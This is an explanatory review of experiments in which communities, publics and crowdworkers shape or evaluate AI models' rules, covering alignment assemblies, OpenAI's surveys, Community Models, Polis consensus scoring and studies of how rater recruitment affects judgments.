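The low share of rules about harm is harder to interpret. The sample conversations dealt with stereotypes and hostility towards the four groups, and the researchers had left out the worst material to spare the participants. Participants therefore had little reason to bring up weapons, which appear in Llama 2's rules, or long-term risks from AI, which appear in Claude's. Different conversations might have led to quite different rules.

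Some rules came from only one community. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants, and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour. In a national vote, rules like these would compete with general ones that almost everybody likes, so small groups may be better at finding such specific rules. The communities also differed in how often they raised each category, but with 9 to 12 people in each community, many of these differences are only two or three rules and could easily be chance.

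DeepMind's researchers did not report training a model on the rules, and they left open whether the rules would reduce harm in practice. They had experts review the whole set against legal, safety and human rights standards. The experts found some tension between those standards and what participants wanted, but the researchers kept this feedback out of the published rules because they wanted the rules to reflect the participants' views. The comparison with Claude's rules is now dated because Anthropic has since replaced them.

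### The alignment assemblies

The Anthropic experiment was one of five "alignment assemblies" on the Collective Intelligence Project's programme for 2023. The group uses the term for public processes, online or in person, that gather input on how AI should behave or be governed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes them as follows:

| Partner or source of participants | Question | Intended use |
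|---|---|---|
| The White House's Summit for Democracy | How will generative AI affect democracy? | Gather a broad range of opinions |
| OpenAI | Which risks does the US public want to measure and reduce? | Inform model tests, release criteria, standards and regulation |
| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | How should Taiwan respond to generative AI? | Structure a government "Ideathon" and inform policy |
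| Anthropic | What principles should AI follow? | Train a model |
| Creative Commons | How should it respond when developers train AI on works under its licences? | Guide the organization's own response |

The overview gives the number of participants only for the Anthropic assembly, which was also the only one of the five to train a model. The OpenAI assembly produced a ranked list of risks, so it would have influenced a model most directly through testing.

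Two of the assemblies had partners with existing ties to the people they consulted. Taiwan's ministry could build on vTaiwan, an established public consultation process. Creative Commons is the partner most like a community organization, because it is a nonprofit with a large following of people who share their work under its licences. But it was asking about its own policy, so it could act on the answer directly and would have to live with the consequences. An organization that passes its members' views to an AI company has no such power over how the company uses them.

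### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments through *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 each for democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries. The winning teams, which included specialists in law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning, tried video discussions, new voting methods and chatbots that interview people about their values.

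Some of the findings in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) support the case for community organizations. Most teams had serious trouble recruiting people with limited digital access, because the platforms they used did not reach them. Some teams also found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. If so, online recruitment affects the results as well as who takes part, and a large sample will not fix that.

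The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, held focus groups online and in person. It then struggled to transcribe them because available speech recognition tools performed poorly in languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon. A local partner can recruit participants, but that helps less if the project's tools can't accurately transcribe what they say.

Other results were more favourable to polling. A team called Collective Dialogues produced guidelines that each had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. In every session, however, a few people thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them. Another team, Inclusive.AI, gave people tokens, which they spread across statements to show how strongly they felt. Participants saw such methods as more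 democratic and fair, provided everyone had an equal say.

Many teams also saw public opinion change often, sometimes from one day to the next. A developer that polls people once and then trains a model on the result can't tell a passing mood from a settled value. OpenAI concluded that a process needs to be thorough enough to find people's more fundamental values and sensitive or frequent enough to detect when their views really change. Repeated polling or a lasting relationship with a community organization could pick up such changes.

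### OpenAI's own surveys

In January 2024 OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August 2025 the company published a survey that led it to change parts of the Model Spec.

The participants lived in 19 countries, and all had to be able to read English. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, they ranked four possible answers, rather than commenting on the Model Spec directly. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience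 and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure depends on how GPT-5 Thinking read the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that many statements in the document are open to interpretation, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. That training will make a model agree with people more often, regardless of what is in the document.

OpenAI used a reasoning model and a human researcher to turn the disagreements into proposals. The researcher caught some things the model missed, such as participants' wish for a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. Internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt, and were less likely to accept changes to the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. An individual on a panel has little chance to ask for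 such a check, but an organization could make it a condition of taking part.

The latest round appears to be OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026). It uses data from the same survey to find out why people preferred some answers to others. For each prompt, participants saw six ready-made criteria for a good answer, such as giving arguments on both sides. They rated each from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

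They then scored models' answers against the criteria. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and the total is divided by the highest score an answer could get. The second part of the formula gives more weight to criteria that more people rated. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater if their average ratings are the same, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

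This puts new ideas at a disadvantage. Nobody else saw the criteria that a participant added, so each new criterion had only one rater. It is reasonable to give one person's rating less weight, but other participants had no chance to support the idea. In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, hundreds of people could vote on a participant's statement. If a concern is common in one community but unfamiliar to whoever wrote the ready-made criteria, a survey like OpenAI's will tend to record it as the view of a few individuals.

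The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request to explain the Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but the short version includes neither. People who live in polygynous families in Senegal might have a view on which matters more, but an international panel of English readers is unlikely to include many of them. A Senegalese women's group or religious association could probably find some.

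To check the scores, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new. Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the combined ranking of everyone who judged a prompt more closely, putting about 75% of the pairs in the right order. OpenAI used the criteria to test five versions of GPT-5 and released the data for other researchers.

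The Model Spec has changed considerably since these participants gave their views. OpenAI released a new version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also dropped most of the rules on style. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now relies more on a model's judgment about how to apply broad values. A community can still test such a model against specific criteria, but if the model does badly, it may be harder to tell which sentence of the document the developer should change.

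### Plans for community assemblies

A campaign active in 2026 would give local groups a larger role. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* proposes making community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international decisions about AI. Connected by Data, a British nonprofit, is the campaign's interim secretariat. The campaign's supporters include research institutes and groups closer to particular communities, such as the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI.

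The campaign scheduled workshops for September 2026, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit that communities could use to hold informed discussions and share their views. It has also called for people to organize assemblies. A local organizer would presumably have much more say over whom to invite and what to discuss than the participants in OpenAI's surveys had. But the campaign aims to influence international governance, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and has not announced an agreement with a developer to train a model on the assemblies' decisions.

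## What happens when a community writes the rules for its own model?

A community can write rules for a chatbot without an agreement with a developer by giving instructions to an existing model. The Collective Intelligence Project built a tool for this, called Community Models, after its 2023 experiment with Anthropic. Three communities wrote constitutions with it and put chatbots online, but their members did not use the chatbots much.

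### From proposals to answers

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a tool with three parts. On a website, members propose principles for the AI and vote on each other's proposals through Polis, the voting system used in the Anthropic experiment. A rule called group-aware consensus then selects the principles that have support in every opinion group. Finally, the software applies the resulting constitution to a chatbot.

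Whoever sets up a community's model has a good deal of influence over it. According to the code repository for collect-intel's *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI*, the organizer describes the community, sets a goal for the model, and adds some initial principles before opening a poll. The software recalculates the consensus scores at intervals and generates a constitution, which the organizer can refine.

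The finished chatbot analyses each question against the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles, and revises it before showing it to the user. Suppose a man whose parole forbids alcohol has had a drink and asks what to do. The first draft might advise him to be open with his parole officer. If the constitution gives lawyers priority over parole officers, the check should catch the conflict, and the revised answer would suggest calling a lawyer first.

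Community Models steers each answer at the time of use, without retraining the model. Huang and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on the public's principles, which changed the numbers inside the model that determine its output. With Community Models, a community can change a rule without paying for a training run, but its rules have to work within everything the developer trained into the model. The repository's setup instructions require an access key to Anthropic's models, so the prototype evidently relied on a commercial model with a company's values already in it. If the company replaces that model, the same constitution may produce different answers.

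The Collective Intelligence Project originally had a broader plan for the platform. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) describes fine-tuning as part of the platform and presents community input as a midpoint between a model personalized for each user and one that gives everyone the same average answer.

### Three communities and their constitutions

A group of Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English that could explain what AI policy would mean for different parts of their society. Their constitution emphasized knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and local examples for technical concepts.

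Some of these demands are for abilities, such as knowing Tamil, that a constitution can't give a model. Telling a model about local circumstances doesn't always help either. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the organization worked with local civil-society groups to test models on practical civic questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied local context.

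The second community was a network of Nigerian digital influencers, who post on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube about anything from fashion to technology. They wanted help with ethical questions about privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. In their constitution, they asked the model to warn them when something might be unethical, to respect the norms of Nigeria's many cultures and religions, and to look for local solutions before outside ones. The rule about local solutions is easier to apply than the one about norms, because a post that suits one religious audience may offend another.

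The third, the Second Life Project, is a community of people returning from long prison sentences and others who live alongside them. MIT Solve's *The Second Life Project*, an application for funding from around 2020, describes shared houses in San Francisco that residents run by consensus, without managers. The community then had about 150 members, of whom about 50 had been in prison and almost all of those were still on parole.

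Members wanted somewhere to ask questions they couldn't safely ask elsewhere. Therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, and the application reports that members' therapists had all required them to waive some confidentiality. Parole violations can lead back to prison, as they did for one founding member after 22 years inside and one year of freedom. The constitution instructed the model to take account of trauma from long imprisonment, to be aware of how parole officers work, and always to put legal counsel before contact with a parole officer.

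The Collective Intelligence Project argues that an outside expert panel would probably not have identified this need. That is plausible for a panel of AI specialists, or for a national poll, in which very few participants would be on parole. A panel that included parole lawyers might well have thought of it. The word "always" could cause trouble, since someone with a deadline to report to an officer may not reach a lawyer in time. Still, the rule corrects advice that sounds sensible to most people but could send a member back to prison.

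The tool may deserve only part of the credit. The biography in the Second Life application closely matches the research director's on the Collective Intelligence Project's staff page, *About CIP*. If they are the same person, the organization had a relationship with this community for several years before asking it for rules. Members might have shared less on a website run by strangers.

The organization has not reported how many people took part in the three votes, and it describes no test of whether the chatbots followed their constitutions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists 22 published models, but these include a model for a university class and two based on quotations from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch. Only three of the six partners named in the 2024 report have a model there: Second Life, the Equiano Institute (which works on AI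 in Africa), and Civis (which works on public consultation in India).

### How votes become rules

Under simple majority rule, 51% of a community could write the whole constitution. Group-aware consensus makes this harder. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the Polis software sorts voters into groups and scores each statement.

The software first places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together. It then tries dividing them into two to five groups and chooses the number that gives the clearest separation. The software leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because there is too little information to place them. The groups reflect only voting patterns, so if a community's women are spread evenly across two opinion groups, the method gives them no protection as women.

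For each group, the software estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement:

P = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It multiplies these estimates across the groups to get the statement's score. The added 1 and 2 pull a group's estimate towards one half when the group has cast few votes, so a single vote doesn't count as unanimity.

Suppose 50 people vote and the software finds a group A of 40 and a group B of 10. The table shows four statements.

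| Statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Total | P for A × P for B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular mainly in group A | 36 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 38 of 50 | 37/42 × 3/12 | 0.22 |
| Popular in both groups | 30 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 38 of 50 | 31/42 × 9/12 | 0.55 |
| Special concern of group B | 12 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 22 of 50 | 13/42 × 11/12 | 0.28 |
| New, with no votes yet | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.25 |

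The first two statements each have 38 supporters, so a simple count would rank them equally. Group-aware consensus ranks the second far higher because most of group B rejects the first. The rule makes it hard for a large group to impose a principle on a smaller one.

The third row shows how the formula can lose a statement that matters to one group. Every member of group B wants it, but it scores about half as much as the statement in the second row. This can happen even if nobody in group A opposes it, because the formula divides by all votes, so a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree". If the Second Life rule about lawyers had gone to a national vote, most people would probably have voted "pass" because they had no idea what parole officers do with information, and the rule would have failed. It survived because the voters were the people it concerned. For a demand like this,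 the choice of who votes matters more than the formula.

A project also has to require a minimum number of votes before relying on the ranking, because in the table a statement with no votes beats one that 38 of 50 people support. Scores also fall as the software finds more groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The formula only ranks statements, so somebody has to decide how far down the list to go, even though the Collective Intelligence Project writes that a statement will fail if one group strongly dissents.

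The scores also don't show whether the winning statements conflict with each other, and the Anthropic experiment had the same gap. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists conflicting proposals from that experiment, including "AI should always be intensely honest" and "AI should always take people's feelings into account". Many people would agree with both, so both could end up in a constitution.

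The method also favours a certain kind of politics. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a study of the organization that created Polis, argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy are also promoting a particular idea of democracy. In Community Models, the contributions that succeed are short sentences that hardly anyone objects to. There is less room for arguments that change people's minds or for lasting disagreement.

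A constitution could record such disagreements instead of dropping them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would have a main wording and one or more minority wordings, with a note of who proposed each and why. An underdetermined provision would deliberately leave a question open until someone uses the model, for example because laws differ between countries. A national constitution could then keep the Second Life rule as a minority wording, and a chatbot for people leaving prison could apply it.

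To keep contested provisions rare, a group would have to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, is shared by a constituency and not just held by individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The rule about lawyers might fail the last test, because whether parole therapists pass on what they hear is a question of fact. If so, it would be better to correct the main text.

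So far Beltoft and colleagues have tested their process only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding body. This is somewhat reassuring about sabotage, but it doesn't show how well a real model would handle a provision with two wordings.

### Why members rarely used the chatbots

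All three communities finished their constitutions, and the Collective Intelligence Project describes them as enthusiastic about the process. But it reports "limited ongoing use" of the chatbots. It gives no usage figures, so it is hard to know how long members used them.

The organization's main explanation is that it had asked communities to write rules for something people use alone. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can rephrase the question or add an instruction, and ordinary chatbots have become good at adapting to individual users. The organization concludes that collective rules belong in systems that no single user controls, such as a school district's AI tutors, a hospital's triage software or a court's case management tools. It also thinks that it should have planned how to get the chatbots to people and that members tended to propose abstract values before identifying concrete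 needs.

This is a reasonable guess, but the three deployments can't confirm it. All were chatbots for individuals, so there was no institutional system to compare them with. The constitutions may have made too little difference. In the Anthropic experiment, paid raters rated a model trained on the public's principles about as highly as one trained on the company's. The chatbots may also have been slower or less convenient than the ones members already had.

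An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Members would see pairs of answers, one from their community's chatbot and one from an ordinary chatbot, without knowing which was which. If they preferred their own chatbot's answers but still didn't return to it, the problem would be distribution or convenience. If they couldn't tell the answers apart, the problem would be the constitution. The organization recommends side-by-side comparisons for future projects.

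Second Life also complicates the idea that individuals can get what they need through prompting. A person who has just left prison may not know that a therapist can report to the parole department, so they wouldn't think to mention it in a prompt. The community's experience could be valuable even in a personal assistant. Members may instead have stayed away because they worried about who could read the chatbot's records, as they might worry about what a therapist passes on. The application to MIT Solve had proposed a team trained in both law and therapy, to give what members said the protection of lawyer-client confidentiality, which a constitution can't provide.

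In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that lets online communities design a bot together. Members of six servers on Discord, a platform where groups run their own chat spaces, used it for five days. They proposed changes to the bot's instructions, tried them out and decided together when to adopt them. As in Community Models, they changed only the instructions, not the underlying model. But the bot worked in a shared space, so one member's preferred behaviour affected the rest.

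Botender also makes abstract values concrete by generating specific situations, showing how the bot would respond under its current instructions, and asking members whether they want that response. In a separate experiment, participants found these situations more useful than ordinary test cases for spotting possible improvements and bringing out disagreements. During the five-day trial, communities adapted the bot to their own needs and norms. This supports the idea that people will work on rules for a bot they share, but Kuo and colleagues had no comparison group with personal chatbots, and the trial was too short to show whether interest would last. Findings from Discord servers also may not apply to very different settings, such as hospitals.

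A community that hands its rules to a shared AI system may come to understand them less well, even if it still writes them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) considers online communities in which volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules. If an AI system takes over enforcement, members get less practice applying the rules and so have less experience to draw on when revising them. Moderators may also keep the AI's instructions secret so that troublemakers can't get around them, or reword rules to suit what the AI can interpret.

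Moving to institutions would also remove the one clear sign that something had gone wrong, which was low usage. Members of the three communities could ignore a chatbot they didn't find useful, but pupils can't ignore their school's AI tutor. Usage would be high even if they disliked every rule, so a project would have to look at complaints or outcomes instead.

The organization has since put more of its effort into evaluating AI models. Its review of 2025 doesn't mention Community Models and concentrates on evaluation projects, including Samiksha and Weval, a platform where civil-society groups and other non-programmers can write tests for AI models. Evaluation fits the organization's advice to start with the questions that existing chatbots get wrong for a community, and it doesn't require members to adopt a new chatbot.

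### Starting from conversations instead of principles

Another way to avoid abstract principles is to let people talk to a model first and work out what they value from their reactions. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) developed a process for this that produces a list of axes, or dimensions on which answers can be better or worse. Developers usually choose these axes themselves, and the standard examples are helpfulness and harmlessness.

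The researchers tried the process with 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all US citizens, and 15 working professionals from India. Both groups considered a history assistant for high-school students, and everyone received $17 an hour. The process had four stages:

1. **Familiarize.** Participants learned about the assistant and practised labelling text, using examples from an unrelated subject so that the researchers would not suggest values to them.
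2. **Interact.** They talked to the assistant about whatever they liked. The MIT students asked about subjects such as the assassination of Malcolm X, and the Indian group about colonial rule and Kashmir.
3. **Reflect.** They labelled the values they saw in the answers, both in their own conversations and in a shared set, and then grouped similar labels.
4. **Discuss.** Each person presented three priorities, and the group agreed on a list of axes with definitions and examples.

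One short answer in the shared set described the 1621 Thanksgiving meal between English colonists and the Wampanoag people as a harvest celebration. MIT students' labels for it ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both groups often used the word "bias", but the Indian professionals were mostly concerned with religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students were more concerned with race and cultural framing. In a Polis vote, both groups would probably have agreed that an AI should be unbiased without anyone noticing that they meant different things.

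The final lists had much in common. Both groups cared about sources, empathy, the difficulty of the language, and whether an answer covers more than one perspective on an event. The Indian list also had axes for which school of thought an answer follows, whether it tells the user how to think, and whether the assistant challenges a question based on a false premise.

Soni and colleagues did not choose representative groups, and men were overrepresented in both, so these differences can't be generalized to Americans and Indians. The discussions also differed in format. Six MIT students met in person, while 12 of the Indian participants met online and lost time to technical problems. The Indian group produced 11 axes and the MIT group six, perhaps partly because the Indian group had less time to combine overlapping ones. Some of its members suggested merging facts and citations, for instance,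 but the final list has a separate axis for each. The Indian participants also disagreed about how well their discussion had built consensus. Some blamed the lack of time, and others their own inflexibility.

The process is demanding for participants. Early on, they labeled answers with terms such as "summary" and "introduction", which describe the text but not its values, so the researchers had to improve the training. *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models* (Raman, 2024), the thesis behind the project, argues that unfamiliarity with AI limits what people can contribute. These participants all spoke English well and had used language models before, so a community without that experience would probably need more preparation. Neither group came from a community organization. For a real history assistant, the researchers recommend recruiting people such as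 teachers, students and members of civil society.

Nobody trained a model on the results, and a list of axes would not be enough to train one. The MIT group's axis on geography, for example, contrasts giving only information relevant to the user's location with adding global context, but doesn't specify which the assistant should do. A developer could use the axes to write instructions for annotators or AI judges, but would still have to ask the community which answers it prefers.

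## Do people judge AI differently depending on how they were recruited?

If members of a disability charity and a group of crowdworkers compare the same chatbot answers and choose differently, the members' experience of disability might explain the difference. Recruiting them through the charity might also explain it, because people who join a charity may be more politically active than other disabled people, or may take more care over a request from an organization they know. Members may also have changed each other's minds at a meeting the charity held beforehand.

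A developer needs to know whether experience, discussion or recruitment explains the difference in judgments. If experience explains it, the developer can hire disabled crowdworkers. If discussion does, the developer can pay strangers to talk to each other, as Google DeepMind did for STELA. Working through the charity improves the judgments only if recruitment itself matters or the charity reaches people whom platforms miss. Neither STELA nor Samiksha can separate these explanations, because STELA compared participants' rules with developers' rules and Samiksha compared people with AI judges.

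### The public, crowdworkers and AI practitioners

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to three groups recruited in different ways. The survey company Qualtrics supplied 743 Americans chosen to match the census. The 755 crowdworkers came from the platform Clickworker, and most of the 175 people who work in AI answered an open call on Twitter. After removing people who had failed more than one attention check, the researchers had 516 people in the census-matched sample, 607 crowdworkers and 140 AI practitioners.

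Each person chose the five values they considered most important for AI systems from a list of 12. In the census-matched sample, 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers also chose safety, performance and privacy most often, but chose accountability less often. Practitioners' choices were more spread out. They picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

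Participants then rated the values in specific cases, such as a clinic that uses AI to diagnose patients or a streaming service that recommends films. On what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, practitioners' ratings were lower than the public's by 0.10 for accountability, 0.08 for privacy and about 0.06 for safety and fairness, after adjusting for traits such as gender, age and politics. Practitioners rated fairness slightly lower here even though they picked it more often from a list. Crowdworkers differed from the public by at most 0.06. The case mattered more than the sample, since people rated accountability and fairness 0.18 lower for a streaming service than for a bank.

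When two values conflicted, the samples mostly agreed on which to prioritize, such as putting privacy ahead of performance. They differed only on performance versus fairness, and the paper is inconsistent about how. Its text describes crowdworkers as less likely than the public to put performance first, but its regression shows they were more likely to.

About 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 27% of the gap between the two groups on fairness. People who reported experiences of discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than other people did. Members of advocacy groups may share political views as well as an experience, so a developer who recruits through these groups could confuse the effects of the two.

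The practitioners' answers matter because their views can end up in training data. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, who sometimes work for the organization building the model. On this evidence, a developer that relies on its own staff could get closer to the public's priorities by hiring crowdworkers.

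### Raters who know the group or the region

The clearest test of whether raters' experience affects their judgments comes from research on online abuse. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues had one vendor recruit three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. All the raters had passed the same screening test. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites, two-thirds of which the researchers had picked because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. Since the vendor recruited everyone in the same way and organized no discussion, differences between the pools should come mainly from who the raters were.

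On average, the differences were small. Control raters' odds of calling a comment an identity attack (a hateful comment about someone's identity) were 0.905 times those of LGBTQ raters. If LGBTQ raters gave 10% of comments that label, control raters would give it to about 9.1%. For toxicity in general, control raters' odds were 0.957 times those of LGBTQ raters and showed no statistically significant difference from those of African American raters. African American raters were slightly less likely than control raters to call a comment an insult.

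Disagreements in both directions partly cancel out in these averages. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* reports that on about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from the African American or LGBTQ pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed. This fits the idea that experience matters most when the subject is one's own group. But with five raters per pool, chance alone would produce some gaps of this size, and comments about identity may divide any set of raters more than other comments do. A second control pool would have shown how much disagreement to expect between pools recruited the same way.

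The screening may also have reduced the differences. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers to at least 75% of 50 sample questions, and the vendor kept the most accurate candidates. The researchers left out ambiguous questions about the two groups, but anyone with an unusual idea of toxicity was still likely to fail.

Judging pictures of a place depends more on local knowledge. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 judgments from 15 to 25 annotators in each of three regions: Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The pictures showed everyday things such as cars, cooking pots and plates of food. Some were real photographs, and models generated the rest from prompts such as "car in Africa". One person from each region did each task.

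Hall and colleagues found that people from a region were more likely than outsiders to accept real photographs of it as representative. Results for generated pictures were mixed overall, but outsiders more readily accepted stereotypes, such as meat-and-potato meals for Europe and rudimentary infrastructure for Africa, while locals more often accepted plain pictures with few regional features. The paper charts these gaps but gives no single effect size. It recommends asking both locals and outsiders, because comparing their answers reveals stereotypes.

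The regions are very broad, so a Nigerian counts as a local for a picture of Kenya. Each picture had one annotator per region, which also makes it hard to tell regional differences from personal ones. Some annotators did not recognize a cooking pot in a photograph from their own region.

People with direct experience can also decide what a test should cover. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ adults about stereotypes that had harmed them. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media, and the chat channels of LGBTQ+ communities and organizations. From the answers they drew 182 stereotypes and built 45,540 pairs of sentences, one about an LGBTQ+ person or group and one making the same claim about straight or cisgender people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the sentence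 about LGBTQ+ people. An unbiased model would score 50, and the average across 20 models was 66.5.

Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further, using either news articles or tweets about LGBTQ+ issues. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news articles and to 49.5 with the tweets. (They report slightly larger falls, of 10.28 and 17.98 points, because their table contains an arithmetic error for one model.) They conclude that a community's own words work better than what others write about it.

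The tweets' advantage over news is smaller than it looks, because the tweets pushed eight of the 16 models below 50, meaning that these models favoured stereotypes about straight or cisgender people instead. The models' average distance from 50 fell from 16.5 points to 9.2 with news and 7.5 with tweets. The researchers also found the tweets by searching for hashtags, so they can't be sure that LGBTQ+ people wrote them. Because no crowdworkers listed stereotypes for comparison, we can't tell what the community survey added to the test.

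For the dataset in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and screened them for long experience of the local culture. Their estimates of a community's values shifted when they substituted people from another culture, and also when they included only some of the community's subgroups. An organization that reaches mostly older or mostly urban members could therefore skew the estimates even if it recruits from the right community.

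### What discussion might add

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India for *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025). Local research partners recruited the participants through institutions, professional networks and earlier studies. Participants wrote prompts for pictures of their own culture, judged the results individually, and then joined four-hour workshops.

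The usual tests check whether a picture is accurate, such as whether it shows the right building. Participants checked accuracy too, but they also noticed when something typical was missing, when details belonged to a different subculture, when parts of a picture did not fit together, and when a picture gave the wrong impression of their country. A Pakistani participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at a press club, because women go there to protest. An Indian participant pointed out that nobody goes boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship.

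They also disagreed about what the pictures were for. Some Pakistani participants wanted more women in Western clothes, to counter the idea that their country is backward. Another replied that the pictures should show the culture, not a small minority of women. One said that ambassadors would want flattering pictures, "but we want to have stray cats and [electricity] poles". An ordinary rating would not record these reasons. A developer that knew them could let users choose between the two kinds of picture.

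This study was qualitative, so it has no effect size. Because it included no outsiders and no group that skipped the workshops, it can't show how much of the detail came from local knowledge and how much from discussion. Participants believed foreigners would miss harmful stereotypes, which fits what Hall and colleagues found.

In the Montréal project on public spaces, most participants modestly preferred the model trained on the community's judgments, but two people who had joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025, *LIVS*). Discussion at the workshops may have taught the others to look for the same things, such as clear walkways and seating. However, two people are far too few to show this, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

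### Evidence on recruitment itself

Recruitment can change the data even when the questions and entry requirements stay the same. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran one five-minute survey on two crowdwork platforms, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. All participants were in the United States and had an approval rate above 98% for earlier work. Its checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as using a language model to answer. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

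Whether an organization's members differ from crowdworkers may depend heavily on the platform. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2022 that crowdworkers were similar to the public, but that may not hold on every platform today. A developer that chose the wrong platform could train its model on answers generated by other models.

No published study appears to have given the same task to members of community organizations and to matched crowdworkers. The closest is *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016), in which feminist and anti-racism activists labelled 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, and workers from the platform CrowdFlower labelled the same tweets.

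The activists found less hate speech than the crowdworkers did. They labelled 13.1% of the tweets sexist and 1.4% racist, while majority votes among crowdworkers gave 19.0% and 5.8%. Waseem measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the activists and the crowdworkers' majority was 0.34 overall, but 0.70 on tweets where all the crowdworkers agreed. Waseem suggests asking activists to focus on the tweets that divide crowdworkers, which would spare the activists much unpleasant work.

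Software trained on the activists' labels scored about 91 out of 100 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, compared with about 86 for software trained on the crowdworkers' labels. Waseem tested each system against labels from its own group, and the activists' labels were easier to predict because the activists labeled more of the tweets "neither". The higher score therefore doesn't show that the activists' labels were better. A baseline that seems to have given every tweet the most common label scored 77.8 on the activists' labels and 70.8 on the crowdworkers', a bigger gap than the one between the trained systems.

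Waseem recruited the activists and the crowdworkers differently, but the two groups also differed in knowledge and probably in politics. Only the activists could skip tweets they were unsure about. Activists' judgments are also not necessarily fairer. Goyal and colleagues cite later research in which a system trained on expert labels flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as those associated with white users.

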